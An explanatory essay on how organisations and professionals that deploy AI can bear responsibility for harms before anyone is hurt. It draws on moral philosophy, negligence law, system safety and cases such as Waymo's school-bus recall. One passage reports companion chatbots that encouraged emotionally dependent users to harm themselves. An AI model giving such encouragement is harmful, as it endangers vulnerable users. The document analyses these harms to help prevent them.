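# Taking responsibility for AI harms before they are visible: what it requires of organisations and professionals who deploy AI

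## What it means to be responsible for a harm that has not yet appeared

Responsibility for AI harms before they are visible covers the duties that organisations and professionals who deploy AI systems have when they could know what might go wrong, but nobody has yet been harmed or nobody has noticed the harm. The subject draws on moral philosophy, law and safety engineering (the discipline of preventing accidents in machines and complex systems). Ryan, Porter and colleagues point out in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that philosophers and lawyers usually look back at events to understand them, while a safety engineer also has to look forward, predict a harm, and prevent it or at least make it rarer or milder.

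Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen. Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable, blameworthy or liable for something that has already happened. Philosophers also call these "prospective" and "retrospective" responsibility, the terms used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*. The two are connected, since people hold a captain responsible after a shipwreck largely because keeping the ship safe was already the captain's job.

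### Deployers and providers

A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others under its own authority. A provider develops the system or sells it under its own name. If a shop buys a program to sort job applications, the shop is the deployer and the software firm that sells the program is the provider.

The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 3* defines them. A provider may be a company, a public authority or a single person, may charge for the system or give it away, and may have had someone else build it. A deployer is anyone using a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a parent who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas is not a deployer. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*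 shows that both terms remain in the consolidated text of that July.

One company can be both provider and deployer. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, develops the driving software and owns the cars that run it. More often the two are separate, and the provider tends to know more about how the system works while the deployer tends to know more about the people it affects.

### Four senses of "responsible"

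In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted the uses of the word "responsible" into a handful of senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to AI and keeps four of the senses.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of something, though not necessarily the only or main cause. A faulty gasket can be responsible in this sense for a car breaking down, even though nobody would blame the gasket.

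Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Parents, for example, are responsible for feeding their children. Adams (2014) notes in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that parents must make sure their children actually eat, and that trying is not enough.

Legal responsibility, or liability, means being subject to punishment or an order to pay. A person can be liable without being to blame. For example, someone who hires a car may owe part of the repair bill after an accident that was entirely another driver's fault, because the contract puts that risk on the hirer.

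Moral responsibility is closer to what people mean by fault. Say a friend promises to collect a child from school, then decides to stay in the pub. No court will hear the case, but the friend deserves the parents' anger. Porter and colleagues explain that the friend is morally responsible because three conditions hold: the friend was a cause of the child being stranded, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result (foreseeability is itself a difficult standard). For blame to be fair, the friend must also have fallen short of a duty or of ordinary care for others.

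Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but not that it can be legally or morally responsible, because no legal system treats AI as a person and the system cannot choose to act differently. Any liability or blame must therefore fall on people or institutions, and people who talk about a "responsibility gap" worry that it will fall on nobody.

Gardner (2008) argues in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that keeping the senses of "responsible" apart matters. Before Hart and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished them, he says, writers on responsibility often talked past one another and even confused themselves, so improbable claims went unnoticed. The same confusion could easily arise with AI. Someone who hears that "the algorithm was responsible", which is true in the causal sense that applies to a gasket, may think that no person was.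 A manager who is told, perhaps correctly, that nobody is to blame yet may also conclude that nobody is responsible yet.

That last inference fails because the four senses of responsibility begin at different times. Nobody can be causally responsible for a harm that has not occurred. Porter and colleagues say that legal liability also requires an actual harm, which is slightly too simple. They cover criminal and civil law but not the public law that governs public bodies, and a driver can be fined for running a red light without hitting anyone. Moral responsibility for an injury has to wait for the injury, but a person can already be answerable for a decision or an omission, such as skipping a test. Role responsibility begins when somebody takes the job. Porter and colleagues describe it as a kind of responsibility to be causally responsible for certain things, as parents are responsible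 for providing dinner.

### Hazard, near miss, incident, harm

A worn stair carpet is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet. If someone trips on it and catches the banister, that is a near miss, an event in which luck or late action prevented harm. If the next person falls and breaks a wrist, the fall is an incident and the broken wrist is the harm.

The most widely borrowed definitions of AI incidents and hazards come from *Name it to tame it*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Harm here means injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property,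 communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined in the same way, except that the development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to harm. Risk is a separate concept, which the EU Act defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a hazard can carry a large or a trivial risk.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the OECD's "incident" and the EU AI Act's "serious incident" both require harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm" events. They treat the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites rules for near misses in two older industries. Under the Basel II banking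 rules, near misses feed into risk management, and international aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of that kind for AI.

In late 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, states that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and after that the feature sometimes sent a car past the bus it was supposed to wait for. Waymo reported twelve traffic citations and no collisions, and said it had updated every affected car by 17 November.

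On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no. The car then drove past the bus's extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles, but there was no crash. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

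In the terms above, the August software was a hazard and the January drive was a near miss, but neither was an incident under the OECD's definition. An organisation that counted only incidents would have recorded none, even though police had already written twelve tickets.

### Four ways a harm can be invisible

The school bus case is an example of the simplest kind of invisible harm, one that has not happened yet. By Waymo's account, no child had been injured as of December 2025. Anyone looking for hazards rather than injuries could still have seen the danger, and Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case in September. The absence of injuries did not close the matter. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles, and most of the violations under review had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe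 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

A harm can also be present already but spread so thinly over many people that each has little to point to. In London Business School's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom*, the management scholar Ioannis Ioannou discusses the consulting firm McKinsey, which runs 20,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 employees. If such arrangements lead to fewer entry-level hires over the years, the people who lose out are graduates who were never interviewed because the jobs were never created. Ioannou presents this only as a possibility, and it would be hard to claim more, because the effect would be difficult to separate from everything else that affects the labour market. A harm like this is a standing condition, meaning that it continues at a low level and no single event marks its start.

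People harmed by an AI system sometimes know that something has happened to them when those who hold the data do not. For example, a firm might score prospective tenants for hundreds of landlords. It would have every score but never meet the families who had to look elsewhere, and each family would know of its own refusal but have no way to see the pattern. Sidhu and colleagues think that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms unless the people affected report them. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in a commercial service whose customers presumably knew whom to call, whereas a family turned down for a flat may not know that a score exists.

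The last kind is the hardest to spot from inside the organisation, because everyone mistakes the harm for normal operation. When a bank's AI fraud filter blocks an honest customer's payment, the bank's system may well log it as a fraud prevented. Automated monitoring mostly looks for anomalies and for numbers that cross a threshold, but here the filter appears to be working as intended, because a wrongly blocked payment looks the same in the log as a rightly blocked one.

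### A benefits agency

A hypothetical case, with invented figures, makes these distinctions easier to follow. A city agency uses an AI agent (software that carries out a task of several steps without a person directing each one) to check 40,000 benefit claims a year. The agent wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the claims. Those 800 people lose an average of 1,500 dollars each, or 1.2 million dollars a year in total. Few of them appeal.

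If an agency's system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of all claims, the share of its refusals that are wrong must be higher, because the agency refuses only some claims. If it received 40,000 claims in a year and refused 8,000 of them, then 800 refusals, or one in ten, would be mistakes. The agency could still truthfully report that its system avoids this error 98 times in 100, which makes the error rate sound tolerable.

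The agency is the deployer, and the company that sold it the agent is the provider. The harm begins only after the launch, when it reaches about fifteen people a week, scattered across a city, with no single event that a newspaper would report. It is unclear whether to record 800 incidents or one, a question that Sidhu and colleagues also list among the open problems. The agency holds the claim files but does not see what a household goes without when the money does not come. Refusals are ordinary for a benefits office, and if the 1.2 million dollars appears in the accounts at all, it appears as money saved.

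An appeal would alert the agency to a wrongful refusal by giving it a specific case to investigate. But so few claimants appeal that the agency could run the system in good faith for a long time without learning that it was wrongly refusing people. Even so, people chose the system and signed the contract, and the agency's staff had duties to claimants before the system refused anyone. What must they settle before the first wrongly refused claimant complains?

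## Why responsibility can be assigned before anyone is to blame

Nobody can blame the benefits agency for a wrongful refusal before it has made one. The argument that the agency already has something to do runs as follows:

1. Somebody can anticipate a harm of this kind.
2. Some person or organisation can make the harm less likely at an acceptable cost.
3. That person or organisation chose to deploy the system, benefits from it, or holds a role that includes the task.
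4. So that person or organisation ought to act now, whether or not anyone could later prove blame.

None of the premises mentions blame, but each is open to doubt.

### Anticipating a kind of harm

No one at the agency can say which of next year's 40,000 claims the software will get wrong, but anticipating a harm does not require identifying the victim. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) considers executives who plead ignorance after a disaster such as an oil spill. He argues that an executive need not have foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure. It is enough that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the team was under pressure to finish fast. The same standard applies to the agency's managers, who need no technical knowledge to foresee that software judging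 tens of thousands of claims will refuse some of them wrongly.

The bar can also sink too low. "Something will go wrong" is true of every project and tells nobody what to do. A more specific prediction, such as "the software will refuse people whose payslips are in an unusual format", suggests a check that somebody could run next week. Alexandra Frye, a consultant who writes for the American Philosophical Association, lists harms that are already specific enough in the Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*. Chatbots invent facts, training data carries old biases, and systems do badly when the world stops resembling the data they learned from. Frye separates this conscious ignorance, in which people know what they do not know, from the ignorance of things nobody has yet imagined. For a harm of the unimagined sort the first premise is false. What remains, on Frye's account, is a duty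 to respond well afterwards, with quick repairs, honest communication and fair compensation. (Negligence law has its own test for where foreseeable harm ends.)

### Being able to do something about it

Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, treats capacity as a basic requirement for assigning responsibility. It makes little sense to make someone responsible for an outcome they cannot affect. Whether they caused anything in the past matters much less.

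The cost is harder to judge. Suppose that a caseworker at the agency, paid 45 dollars an hour, spends twenty minutes reading the file behind each of the 8,000 refusals before the letter goes out, and catches three quarters of the mistakes. The check costs 120,000 dollars a year and gets 600 people a total of 900,000 dollars that the agency already owed them. Because the agency pays both the caseworkers and the claimants, its own budget shows the check as a loss of just over a million dollars. A finance director could read those figures correctly and call the loss unacceptable, even though most of it is money the agency owed anyway.

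If the agency could read only 2,000 files, it would still have a reason to read them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* that people can meet a responsibility partly or fully, because the result is what counts, and results come in degrees.

### Who has to act

Something has to tie a task to a particular person or organisation. A retired programmer in another city might find the agency's mistakes more cheaply than its own staff could, but nobody would say that the job was hers. Hedlund discusses three ties: having contributed to the problem, benefiting from it, and being in a position to act. These ties can point to different people or organisations. The company that built the agency's software contributed to the errors, the agency saves money because of them, and the head of claims is in a position to order a check.

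The most familiar source of responsibility is a role. The standard example is Hart's story of a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reproduces in *Responsibility: Anglo-American Perspectives*. The captain loses the ship with everyone aboard and insists that the winter storms were responsible. Courts find him responsible in criminal and civil proceedings, but the safety of the passengers and crew would have been his responsibility even if the ship had returned safely.

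Goodin gives this kind of responsibility a general form: "A ought to see to it that X." A is a person or organisation and X is a state of affairs, such as the dog being fed. A duty, in his vocabulary, prescribes a specific action by A, whereas a responsibility prescribes a result and leaves the method open. A can feed the dog, or get someone else to do it. But seeing to it requires at least three things of A:

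- to make sure that some process is in place that will bring X about;
- to check from time to time that the process is still working;
- to change or replace the process when it no longer seems likely to succeed.

Suppose the owner never checks whether the dog has been fed, but it fills up on scraps from the neighbours' bins. Goodin would still call the owner irresponsible. The same goes for a benefits agency if nobody checks its software during a month when it happens to make no mistakes.

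The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel uses nearly the same formula. As Hedlund explains his view, a person with forward-looking responsibility must supervise the outcome but need not produce it personally. This suits AI deployment, where the person in charge rarely writes the software or reads every output.

Some harms result from many people's actions, with no one person in charge. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) discusses the global clothing trade, in which production, distribution and marketing stretch across many countries. She sets aside what she calls the liability model, which looks back to isolate a perpetrator. On her "social connection" model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice has a responsibility to help remedy it. That fits a standing condition such as a slow decline in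 entry-level jobs, to which thousands of employers might each contribute a little. But the model gives any one employer less practical guidance, because Young holds that people can discharge this shared responsibility only through collective action.

Besides the three premises, the conclusion needs the assumption that people with a tie of this sort ought to prevent harm when the burden of doing so is acceptable. Someone who thinks that we must avoid harming others, but need not make a special effort to help them, might reject this assumption. That person should still accept the conclusion about the agency, because the agency sends the refusals and so takes part in any harm they cause. The argument is weaker when applied to someone whose only tie is benefit, such as a person whose pension fund owns shares in the software company.

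### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. This well-known argument seems to count against assigning responsibility before anyone is to blame. It starts from a condition that most philosophers accept in some form, that people are responsible only for what they control. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

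For ordinary machines, responsibility follows a simple rule. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who switches it on signals that they accept responsibility for using it. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Matthias then argues that learning machines break the rule, in five steps:

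1. Programmers lose control as techniques advance. They once wrote every instruction, but they cannot read off what a trained neural network has learned and can only test how it behaves.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, and nobody controls those either.
3. A machine that adapts while in use learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works and cannot all be removed beforehand.
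4. People often cannot supervise it, because it is too fast, because it has information that they lack, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular delay, and Matthias thinks no one else could have controlled it either. If it would be unjust to hold them responsible, there is a gap between the harm and the people who might answer for it.

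The argument has some force against blame for a single event but much less against responsibility in advance, as Matthias's own footnotes show. In one, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual did not properly advertise the dangers. In another, he considers the statistic that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance, and dismisses it because it does not rule out errors. That is fair if the question is who should answer for a particular delay, but somebody deciding whether to install the lift, or how often to inspect it, needs that kind of figure. The benefits agency, too, can act on its error rate without predicting any single refusal.

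### Three replies to the gap

Frye replies that the gap mostly does not exist. In business uses of AI, the deployer typically decides what the system is for, what limits it has, who monitors it and where problems are escalated, and so has considerable control even if nobody can explain a given output. Frye cites companies that denied responsibility and fared badly. Air Canada was found liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, and SafeRent, a tenant-screening company that said it only made recommendations, paid a significant settlement. The legal evidence is weaker than Frye suggests, since a settlement is not a finding of liability. The point about control is sound for a large company that configures its own system, but it does not cover a customer who takes what the provider offers.

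Another reply is that people can take on responsibility voluntarily. Someone who promises to deliver a wedding cake by noon owes the couple an explanation if snow closes the road, even though nobody controls the snow. A hospital could likewise promise, before it switches on a diagnostic system, to explain the system's mistakes to patients, correct them and pay for the consequences. Matthias comes close to this idea when he remarks that an operator signals acceptance by switching a machine on. He thinks the acceptance lapses when the machine becomes unpredictable, but a promise can cover unpredictable events, and people often want promises for that reason.

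A promise of this kind gives an injured patient someone to turn to. It does not make the hospital blameworthy for harm it could not have prevented, and it places no responsibility on hospitals that make no such promise. Voluntary acceptance therefore adds to the responsibilities that come from deploying a system, benefiting from it or holding a role, but cannot replace them. It can also commit the speaker to little. Thompson observes that officials who declare "I accept full responsibility" often strengthen their own position and shut down inquiry into who did what. The declaration is worth more if the speaker makes it before the harm and says what they will do.

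The most developed reply is *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which gives the example of a research-group leader who hands her email to an AI agent. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, drafting replies, booking meetings and declining unimportant requests. If she approved each action, she might as well do the work herself, and if she looked only at overall figures, she would miss what matters. So she sets out beforehand what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should weigh, and when it must refer back to her. Afterwards she reads the records and revises the instructions.

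Suppose the agent's many small refusals gradually cut a student off from supervision. For Baum and colleagues, the question is whether her instructions and checks were good enough for someone in her role. She owes the student an answer whether or not she foresaw any particular refusal. She may be able to justify what happened by showing that the refusals were right, or to excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known about the flaw in her instructions. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

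They call this strict moral answerability. "Strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention or negligence. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer only for harms she had an opportunity to avoid, and that an unforeseeable harm offers no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a response by Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, who argues that although she may have had no chance to respond at the moment of harm, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that *type*, which is enough. The response works for leaked confidences and neglected students, which any supervisor should guard against. It does not work for a type of harm that nobody had reason to guard against, so strict answerability fails in about the same cases as the first premise.

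Baum and colleagues also argue that holding one person more responsible for a harm does not make anyone else less responsible. The research leader and the company that built her agent can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Well before AI agents, Goodin similarly argued that if nine people conspire in one murder, each is fully responsible for it, so there are nine full shares of responsibility. The common defence in which deployer and provider blame each other therefore fails. Compensation is different, because a claimant who is owed 1,500 dollars should receive it only once, whoever pays. Baum and colleagues leave open the question of compensation.

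Their account covers one person who supervises one or more agents. They say it would need further work to cover cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge. The benefits agency is such a case. Its head of claims may not be free to write the instructions, as the research leader is, because the agency also has a budget office, a legal department and a contractor.

### If everyone is responsible

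So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who could not have prevented the result, and blaming the whole organisation treats the careless and the careful alike.

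Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that people have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle, and that this conclusion comes mainly from the method used to look for responsibility. Thompson himself thinks investigators could find many more responsible individuals than they usually do. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because everyone involved could offer it and then nobody would be responsible. But he also thinks that even after an inquiry has given each person a fair share of blame for an oil spill, the damage can far exceed anything those individuals did.

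Assigning responsibility in advance seems at first to make matters worse. If the provider, the agency, its managers and its caseworkers are all responsible for preventing wrongful refusals, each may assume that another is doing it. The claim that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse. People who are all fully answerable for an outcome usually still have to divide the tasks involved. Two employees can both be fully answerable for an unlocked shop, but if each believes that the other locked it, it stays open all night.

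That is roughly Thompson's own solution. After a failure, he would have the organisation appoint particular people to monitor its structure and make or recommend changes before the next failure. If they neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many hands contribute to the next disaster. These people should be independent enough to resist pressure and knowledgeable enough to spot trouble, but the two qualities conflict because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson admits the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands. Still, the objection is right that a general statement that "we are all responsible" achieves little until the organisation has named these people.

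### A duty without a sanction

Goodin is sympathetic to the view that a responsibility is empty if nobody can be punished for neglecting it. He says that assigning people tasks would make no sense if nobody were going to hold them to account for how they performed. Hedlund reports that the point is disputed, and sides with those who think forward-looking responsibility can exist without the backward-looking kind.

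The disagreement matters less than it seems, because an organisation can hold someone to account without waiting for a harm. The agency's director can ask in March whether anyone read February's refusals. If nobody did, the head of claims has already failed to make sure they were checked, and the director can say so, or give the task to somebody else, before any claimant has appealed. The objection is strong when the director never asks and no outsider can. The head of claims may then have a real moral duty, but it has very little effect on what happens.

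### A small firm that cannot see inside its tool

The argument is easiest to accept for a public agency with a large staff. It is harder to accept for a letting agency with eight employees that subscribes to software for scoring prospective tenants. The firm sees a score and a recommendation. It cannot inspect the model or the data behind it, and the provider may change either without notice. The figures that follow are invented. The firm handles 600 applications a year, and the software advises against 90 of them.

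The firm can anticipate the harm without seeing inside the software, because tenant screening that disadvantages minority applicants is a known problem.

Porter and colleagues propose four tests for whether a role responsibility is appropriate: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. Making sure the software is fair fails at least the test of achievability, but reading the file behind every negative recommendation before turning anyone away passes. At fifteen minutes a file, this takes less than 23 hours a year. An employee who did it would catch the software's mistake when it had confused an applicant with someone else of the same name.

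She would probably not catch discrimination. Suppose that in one year the software advises against 63 of 450 applicants from the majority group (14 per cent) and 27 of 150 from a minority (18 per cent). With numbers this small, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance in about one year in four even if the software treated both groups alike. A provider with 300 such customers would have 180,000 applications, and could be practically certain that the same gap was not due to chance. The provider can therefore detect this harm, if it records or can estimate which group applicants belong to, and should bear most of the responsibility for doing so.

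The letting agent is still responsible, because it chose the software and profits from it. It can ask the provider for the comparison that it cannot make itself. If the provider refuses, the firm can go back to judging applications by hand, as it presumably did before, since 600 a year is a manageable number. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that high-risk AI agents should not be deployed until someone can properly oversee them.

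If every competitor used such software and every provider refused to answer questions, the owner might say that there was no choice. Thompson often hears that plea from officials, and replies that having few options limits what anyone can fairly demand but does not remove responsibility. One small customer has little power over a provider, but three hundred acting through a trade association could make the comparison a condition of renewing their subscriptions. Young had this kind of collective action in mind.

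## When an AI harm counts as foreseeable

Courts have long had to decide which harms people should anticipate, mostly in negligence cases. Negligence is the branch of tort law that compensates people harmed by others' carelessness. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that American courts can consider foreseeability at each of these steps. A deployer can apply the same tests before anything goes wrong, because they depend on what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time.

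### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it comes about need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys explored it, a lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because, although nobody would have predicted an explosion, anyone could have predicted that a child who played with a paraffin lamp might get burned. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship's crew let furnace oil leak into Sydney harbour, and welding at a wharf set it alight. The ship's charterers did not have to pay for the fire because, on the evidence in that case, the crew could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water.

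The outcome then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of harm. Abungu imagines an AI agent that runs a home's appliances and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The resident's lawyer will call this a fire from an unattended stove, while the developer's lawyer will call it a novel sequence of events inside software that nobody fully understands. Both descriptions are true, and different judges could reach opposite results on the same facts.

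Abungu sides with the resident, arguing that developers often give up interpretability for performance and should not benefit from unpredictability they chose. Abungu concludes that courts should treat as foreseeable the general risk that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The proposal covers personal injury under US law and is aimed at developers. It has less force against deployers, who made none of the design choices, although they did choose to buy an opaque tool. The category is also so broad that it covers almost any injury an agent could cause. Abungu accepts that courts would still have to look closely at whether the defendant was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

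*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* starts from the opposite premise, that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors. It argues that these errors leave a "foreseeability gap" in tort law, which relies on foresight, and that liability should depend instead on the reason for the failure. Many individual errors are indeed unforeseeable, but a precaution often works without anyone knowing the reason for the failure. A switch that stops the stove from lighting when the kitchen is empty prevents the fire whatever went wrong in the agent. A sensible test therefore describes the harm at the level of detail at which someone could have guarded against it.

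### How much care is enough

Every bus company can foresee that one of its buses will eventually hit somebody, and nobody concludes that it must stop running buses. The best-known way to decide how much care is due comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew accidentally set a barge adrift in New York harbour, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore. To decide whether the owner was careless to leave it unattended, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Care is due when

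B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula, and juries seldom do. They usually decide what a "reasonably prudent person" would have done, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. But someone planning ahead may have figures or be able to get them.

The benefits agency's 800 wrongful refusals cost claimants 1.2 million dollars a year. Suppose an outside firm offers to check the software's decisions for 300,000 dollars a year, and the check would halve the errors. It would save claimants 600,000 dollars, twice what it costs, so the agency ought to buy it. The agency cannot subtract the benefits it would have wrongly withheld without the check, because the formula counts losses to other people.

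The value of a further precaution depends on how much more loss it would prevent. The answer would therefore change if the agency already had caseworkers who read the file behind every refusal and caught three quarters of the mistakes. Only 300,000 dollars of loss would then remain, and the outside check would prevent half of it but cost twice as much as it saved.

A real agency would not know its error rate at launch, though. The table shows how much depends on that rate, assuming no other safeguard is in place.

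| Error rate | Wrongful refusals a year | Loss to claimants | Saved by the check | Worth 300,000 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | $300,000 | $150,000 | No |
| 1% | 400 | $600,000 | $300,000 | Breaks even |
| 2% | 800 | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| 3% | 1,200 | $1,800,000 | $900,000 | Yes |

Suppose the managers think rates of 0.5 per cent and 3 per cent are equally likely. The check would then save 525,000 dollars on average, so the agency should buy it even without knowing the rate. It would do better to find out first by having a caseworker read 500 of the 8,000 refusals, which would cost about 7,500 dollars. She would find about a dozen mistakes if the rate were low and about 75 if it were high, a difference too big to be luck. Because finding out costs so little, ignorance of the rate is a poor excuse for managers who never looked.

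At an error rate just under 1 per cent, the formula would not require the agency to buy the check, even though the agency would wrongly refuse almost 400 people a year. Anyone who thinks claimants have a right to payment may object to the whole approach, saying that the price of a check is no reason to withhold the money. The formula governs only spending on prevention, which partly answers the objection. The agency still owes the money to each person it wrongly refused, however expensive the mistake would have been to prevent.

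These figures illustrate the reasoning and do not predict how a court would rule. Courts award damages for purely financial loss much less readily than for injury or damaged property, and they are cautious about negligence claims over public bodies' decisions. Statutes can also require checks that the formula would not.

### When nobody else takes the precaution

A deployer may be liable for failing to do checks even if its competitors do none either, because common practice is evidence of what is reasonable but the court decides. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast lost the barges in a storm. Working radio receivers would have picked up weather warnings, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter, but most owners did not equip their tugs with radios. Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt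 a useful device.

The rule is less harsh on small deployers than it sounds. A radio receiver was cheap and easy to buy in 1928, but the letting agency with eight employees cannot buy a discrimination test that needs the records of 300 firms. Its competitors' failure to run such a test therefore counts more in its favour, though it has no such excuse for not reading the files.

### Dangerous arrangements rather than strange outputs

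Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) treats an AI hazard as a set of socio-technical conditions, meaning an arrangement of people, technology and organisation that makes harm likely. The main risk factors are what the system allows people to do, the context in which they use it, and how the organisation around it works. Lawyers who find AI harms unforeseeable tend to picture a bizarre output with a hidden technical cause, which the paper argues is the wrong thing to look for.

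The argument draws on the engineering field of system safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident in worst-case surroundings. The paper also recommends defining the system broadly enough to include conditions that its designers can control. At the benefits agency, the hazard on this view is that software refuses claims, nobody reads the files, and few claimants appeal. The worst-case surroundings might be a month in which a large employer changes the format of its payslips. The managers set up the other conditions themselves, although they could not have predicted the payslip change.

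This is also why the vendor's accuracy score is of little use in foreseeing harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of how well a model sorts cases, argues that safety depends on the whole arrangement and that claims about a component mean little without a context of use. A system that is right 98 per cent of the time would be fairly safe in an office that rechecks every refusal, but could do serious harm in one that rechecks none.

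In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser discusses users who became emotionally dependent on companion chatbots and acted on encouragement to harm themselves. Some companies marketed these chatbots to people with mental ill-health, let children use them, and offered personas such as a "possessive girlfriend". Computer scientists had known since the 1960s that people grow attached even to crude conversational programs. Given these facts, Fraser thinks that dependency and incitement to self-harm were not hard to foresee, even though no one could have predicted the particular messages.

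Providers and deployers can foresee different harms because they see different conditions. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many possible uses that it may be difficult to show that its developer should have foreseen a particular one. Companies that build or deploy an application based on the model have a narrower purpose in mind. The taskforce also thinks an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already sent out updates to address risks of harm. That could discourage safety updates, unless courts treat developers who never send any at least as strictly.

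A weakness of looking for conditions is that, after an accident, an investigator can nearly always find some condition that seems to have made the accident likely.

### Reasons to distrust claims of foresight

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The benefits agency faces a small version of this dilemma. Before it signs the contract, it can still decline, but it has no results from its own claimants. Three years later it has plenty of results, but the caseworkers who could do the work by hand have left.

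Sceptics can also point to failed predictions. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre on free expression at Columbia University, defends anticipating the effects of AI but describes some of these failures. Writers warned that the internet would trap people in echo chambers, that targeted advertising would turn them into puppets, and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions. The actual effects were much more complicated. The essay attributes the failures to a habit of predicting a technology's effects from the technology alone, without considering the institutions and people who will use it.

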